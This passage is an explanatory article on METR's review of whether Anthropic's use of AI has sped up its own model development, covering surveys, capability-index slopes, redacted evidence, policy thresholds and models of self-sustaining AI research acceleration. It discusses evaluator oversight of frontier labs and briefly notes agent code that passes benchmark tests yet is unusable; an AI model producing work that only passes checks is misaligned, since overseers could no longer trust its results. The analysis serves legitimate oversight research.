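METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also argued that AI could speed up progress dramatically without fully replacing any researcher, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction, and that a survey about replacing researchers would not detect this.

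METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage, using more neutral wording, and surveying more people. It also advised Anthropic to report how much access each person had to the model. That matters because employees were predicting what the model could do with better tools after using it for an unknown length of time.

### Who benefits from a high or low figure

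Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a claim that its own engineers work several times faster also advertises the product. High figures can attract investors too, and in November 2026 the company was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. High productivity figures also strengthen the case for slowing AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive made in September.

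A low figure is more convenient in a safety report because it lets the company say it hasn't reached a threshold in its own policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator.

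KSL reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

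In mid-2026, Anthropic's employees reported about sixfold gains in their own output, while the company said its research had not yet doubled in speed. Both could be accurate, since individual output and the pace of research are different quantities, but a company can quote whichever figure suits its audience.

Outside reviewers have fewer reasons to favour either figure, though they are not fully independent. METR accepts no payment for this work but receives free access to models from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review. METR says it wants to limit such rights to removing sensitive information.

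Admissions against a company's interest are more credible than claims that serve it. Anthropic weakened its own headline figure by saying that the true gain in March was probably below 4. In its private August report, it conceded that the speedup might exceed 2, but it left this out of the public version.

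## Has model progress itself sped up?

People can work faster without their company's models improving any faster. To find out whether model progress had sped up, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their main conclusion, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those that a program or another model can grade) at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

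According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR doubted that the pace would double. It reasoned that progress depends heavily on growth in computing power and that further improvements get harder to find, so a doubling would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input.

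### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers, and the efficiency of its training methods over time. METR also saw data on lines of code, pull requests, and spending on agents, along with internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. It interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, except the most sensitive ones.

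Anthropic still had some influence over what METR learned. It withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases, and the two employees who worked most closely with METR collected and analysed data and commented on METR's work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help made METR less likely to misread the data, but it also made METR depend on Anthropic's own analysts.

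### Comparing two slopes

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind places models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It typically assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and k controls how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose k is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points more capable scores 73%, one 20 points more capable scores 88%, and one 30 points more capable scores 95%. Equal steps on the index add fewer and fewer percentage points to the benchmark score, so someone who looked only at raw scores might think that progress was slowing.

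METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. In an invented example, a company's best model scores 120 in October 2023, 150 in October 2025 and 180 in October 2026. The index rises by 15 points a year in the first period and 30 in the second, so progress speeds up by a factor of 30 ÷ 15 = 2.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about 23 months of progress in 12, with a range of 18 to 34 months, and even the low end is a clear acceleration on the index.

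METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval, and it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The wider range presumably allows for uncertainties that the interval ignores, such as whether a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, and "about twice" is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

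### One jump or a faster trend

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 index points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it, within the margin of error. One model clearly above the line isn't enough to show whether the trend has changed.

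It takes time to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace. In the table below, two invented companies start at 150 points after gaining 15 a year. One jumps 6 points once and then returns to its old pace. The other gains 27 points a year from the start.

| Time since the start | Score after one jump | Apparent acceleration | Score on a faster trend | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 163.5 | 1.8 times | 163.5 | 1.8 times |
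| 12 months | 171 | 1.4 times | 177 | 1.8 times |
| 24 months | 186 | 1.2 times | 204 | 1.8 times |

After six months, the two companies look identical. After a year, the one that jumped once is falling back towards its old trend.

According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Thezvi grants that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single step and that the pace has otherwise not changed, but he thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it added data from the newer models.

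Those models are also the furthest from October 2025, so a mistake in how they are scored or dated would change the slope of the later line more than the same mistake in a model from December. For example, if the older models were dated by their release and the new ones by the end of training, two months before they could have been released, the latest year of data would contain 14 months of progress. Correcting for this would lower a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6.

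### Was the earlier period unusually slow?

An unusually slow starting period makes a later acceleration look larger. METR lists this as one way its estimate could be too high, because there are reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. In the invented example, if the company's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, a later pace of 28.5 would be an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9.

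Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos may only have brought Anthropic level with its rivals, since the company had been behind on Epoch AI's index. Catching up is usually easier than leading because a company can learn which methods work from its rivals' releases.

Progress across the industry sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score from any developer began rising about 90% faster in April, almost exactly when METR's comparison period starts. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that models can complete began growing about 40% faster in October. A company that only kept up with the industry from March 2024 would already have set a fast baseline.

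Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, while METR tracks one company's models on a different version of the index. Multiplying the two accelerations (1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6) therefore would not show that progress is now 3.6 times as fast as in 2023.

Choosing a date at which the trend changes can also mislead, especially if the researcher chooses it after seeing the data, because some date will usually make the later slope look steep. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids choosing a date. It fits several types of curve, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper, and checks which best predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies could have built this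 new kind of model without AI doing any of the research.

### Ruling out faster growth in computing power

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still matters, but if a company triples its training compute every year, that adds roughly the same amount to the index each year. Compute would make the line steeper only if it grew faster.

Suppose that compute contributed 8 of the 15 points the invented company gained each year, and better methods, data and everything else contributed 7. If the company now gains 30 points a year and compute still contributes 8, everything else contributes 22. That is about 3.1 times as much as before, although total progress has only doubled. Ruling out compute as the cause therefore makes the doubling harder to explain, which is why METR called such an acceleration surprising.

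Todd had suggested that Anthropic might have made one unusually large increase in training compute, bringing forward progress that it could not repeat. He based this on the price of Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use and so might be about five times larger. METR could check Anthropic's compute figures, so its conclusion is more reliable than an inference from prices.

However, METR's statement covers only training compute. Researchers also need chips for small experiments that test ideas before a large training run, and agents need chips to operate. More compute for either could speed up research even if training compute grew at its usual rate.

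### The estimate that AI caused 80%

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but says the number is very uncertain. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani describe the link to AI as the researchers' guess.

The guess rests partly on ruling out other causes. Growth in training compute did not speed up, while the use of AI grew enormously. But this reasoning works only if every other cause has been considered. Anthropic could also have hired better researchers, found a new training method or started using better practice tasks. METR saw staff numbers and records crediting progress to particular people, which helped it judge some of these possibilities. It concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

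That timing fits Anthropic's own ratings, which put Claude-led work at less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. The index had been rising faster since October 2025, so the early acceleration probably did not depend on AI leading much research.

Interviews and surveys are the other main evidence. METR found them consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but almost any survey answer could fit that conclusion. Suppose research output rises in proportion to uᵃ, where u is uplift and a is again how heavily output depends on people. An uplift of 4 doubles output when a is 0.5, and the uplift of 12 from the informal Slack polls doubles it when a is about 0.28. Both values of a are plausible, so the surveys can't show whether the doubling came from AI.

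Nobody can observe how the same company would have developed models without AI over the same year. A randomized trial would need some research teams to give up AI for months, and METR has already found it hard to persuade individual developers to give it up for single tasks. An easier test would be to compare when different teams started using agents and check whether the parts of training they worked on improved soon afterwards. METR had data that could support this comparison, since it saw each team's survey answers and the history of training efficiency in different areas. However, better teams might also adopt agents earlier, which would make it hard to tell whether the agents caused the improvement.

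The 80% can also mean two things. If it is a share of the extra progress, AI contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. If the causes multiply each other, AI raised the pace by a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67. Either way, AI accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times, somewhat less than the doubling in the headlines.

### Progress the index can't see

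The AECI measures tasks that a program or a model can grade, and METR warns that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated as much. Developers can train models on gradable tasks through reinforcement learning, so scores on them are likely to rise faster than models' ability to decide what a project needs.

METR's earlier work shows that code can pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research reports, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark.

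Counting unusable changes that pass the tests exaggerates acceleration only if their share of passing changes is growing. If half of passing changes were unusable in both periods, the number of usable changes would have grown as fast as the number of passing ones. If the unusable share rose from a third to a half, useful work would have grown more slowly than the scores.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR has not said which set of errors is larger.

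### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

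The missing evidence might not have settled the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. But readers can't check whether METR chose the most reasonable interpretation, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In his statement, which ETV Bharat quotes in full, he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off.

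His argument is strong for details a competitor could copy, such as which training methods had improved most. It is weaker for overall estimates. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, but a rival couldn't learn how to match Anthropic's rate of improvement just from knowing what it is. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to keep quiet about its methods and pace, whether or not disclosure was dangerous.

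Developers and evaluators were arguing about this before METR's report appeared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, and that by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had apparently changed.

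Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it would reserve the right to approve reports from new evaluators. METR's report shows that evaluators' control over their conclusions may be worth little if they don't also control the evidence. One remedy would be to let a second group read the full version. Thezvi goes further and suggests that the US Congress subpoena it.

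### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published several estimates before METR's, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Source of the estimate | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | Speed of research with AI, compared with no AI | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speedup, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5 times |
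| By November 2026 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth of the index, compared with the earlier rate | About 1.7 times |
| November 2026 | METR, from the index | The same, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| November 2026 | METR's overall judgement | Pace on well-specified tasks, compared with the earlier rate | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks is poor evidence that research sped up during those weeks, because the 1.5 is a minimum and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from adding models.

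The August figure, from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), compares research with AI to research without it. METR's compares research now to research in an earlier period, when Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI. Suppose AI made research 1.2 times as fast as unaided work in the earlier period and makes it 2 times as fast now. AI would then have sped up progress between the two periods by a factor of only 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67.

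### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. That threshold seems to be close to a doubling of research speed, because Anthropic kept using a factor of 2 as its comparison in August.

Anthropic has had to rely more on such comparisons because its tests no longer distinguish between its models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had reached their limit.

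Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold rests on METR's November report and her own reading of the policy. The central estimates support her if the policy counts any doubling of the rate of progress, but less well if AI has to cause the doubling. If AI were responsible for 80% of the acceleration, progress would have to reach between 2.25 and 2.4 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it. That is above METR's central estimate but within its range. The acceleration could also be lower than the central estimate, and at 1.5 times the old rate Anthropic would be below the threshold under either reading.

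Even clearly crossing a threshold might have few automatic consequences. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the current policy is built around flexibility and that Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks its most important commitments are to publish risk reports every three to six months, to maintain a plan for improving safety, and to require approval from senior executives, the board and an independent trust before big advances in capability. On that reading, crossing a threshold mainly obliges Anthropic to explain why it considers its safeguards good enough.

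An explanation still has some value, because outsiders can criticise it. METR, for example, judged in its review of the August risk report that the public version understated the acceleration. In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands relative to the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

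### Could the acceleration feed itself?

If AI helps Anthropic build better models, and those models help even more with the next ones, progress could keep getting faster. It could also speed up once and then level off. In a July 2026 note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR introduce a paper that models whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration without outside help.

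The outcome depends on a race between two effects. Better AI makes researchers more productive, but each improvement is also harder to find than the last. Suppose that every doubling in the efficiency of a company's training methods makes its research effort m times as large, and that the next doubling takes n times as much effort as the last. Then

time for next doubling = (n / m) × time for last doubling

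Each doubling takes less time than the one before if m is larger than n, and more time if m is smaller. In the invented cases below, n is 1.4 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| What increases research effort | m | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds 20% | 1.2 | 12 months | 14.0 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
| AI adds 20%, and the company adds 30% more chips and staff | 1.56 | 12 months | 10.8 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
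| AI adds 60% | 1.6 | 12 months | 10.5 | 9.2 | 8.0 |

Progress speeds up in the last two rows, and the times are almost the same, but only the speedup in the last row is self-sustaining. In the middle row, progress would start to slow, as it does in the top row, once the company stopped buying chips and hiring.

The trend in the last row can't continue forever either. If every doubling took 12.5% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 96 months. Something such as a shortage of chips or data, or the time needed to train a model, would have to slow the trend before then.

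METR's November findings don't show which of these cases Anthropic is in. A single ratio between the old and new pace depends on both how fast research effort is growing and how fast research is getting harder, so neither can be determined from it alone. The ratio also can't distinguish a continuing acceleration from a one-time increase in speed, which would happen if agents doubled researchers' output and then stopped improving.

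The findings make a self-sustaining loop more plausible. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. In the model's terms, this is some evidence that n is not very large. But METR is not confident about this. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

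Anthropic's use of AI suggests a weaker feedback loop. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. As long as people are needed for those contributions, their time limits how much each better model can add.

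Forecasts differ by years, depending on which trend people extend. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's ratings of its own research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. In February 2026, before most of the evidence above existed, Kwa at METR used a simpler model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated around 2032.
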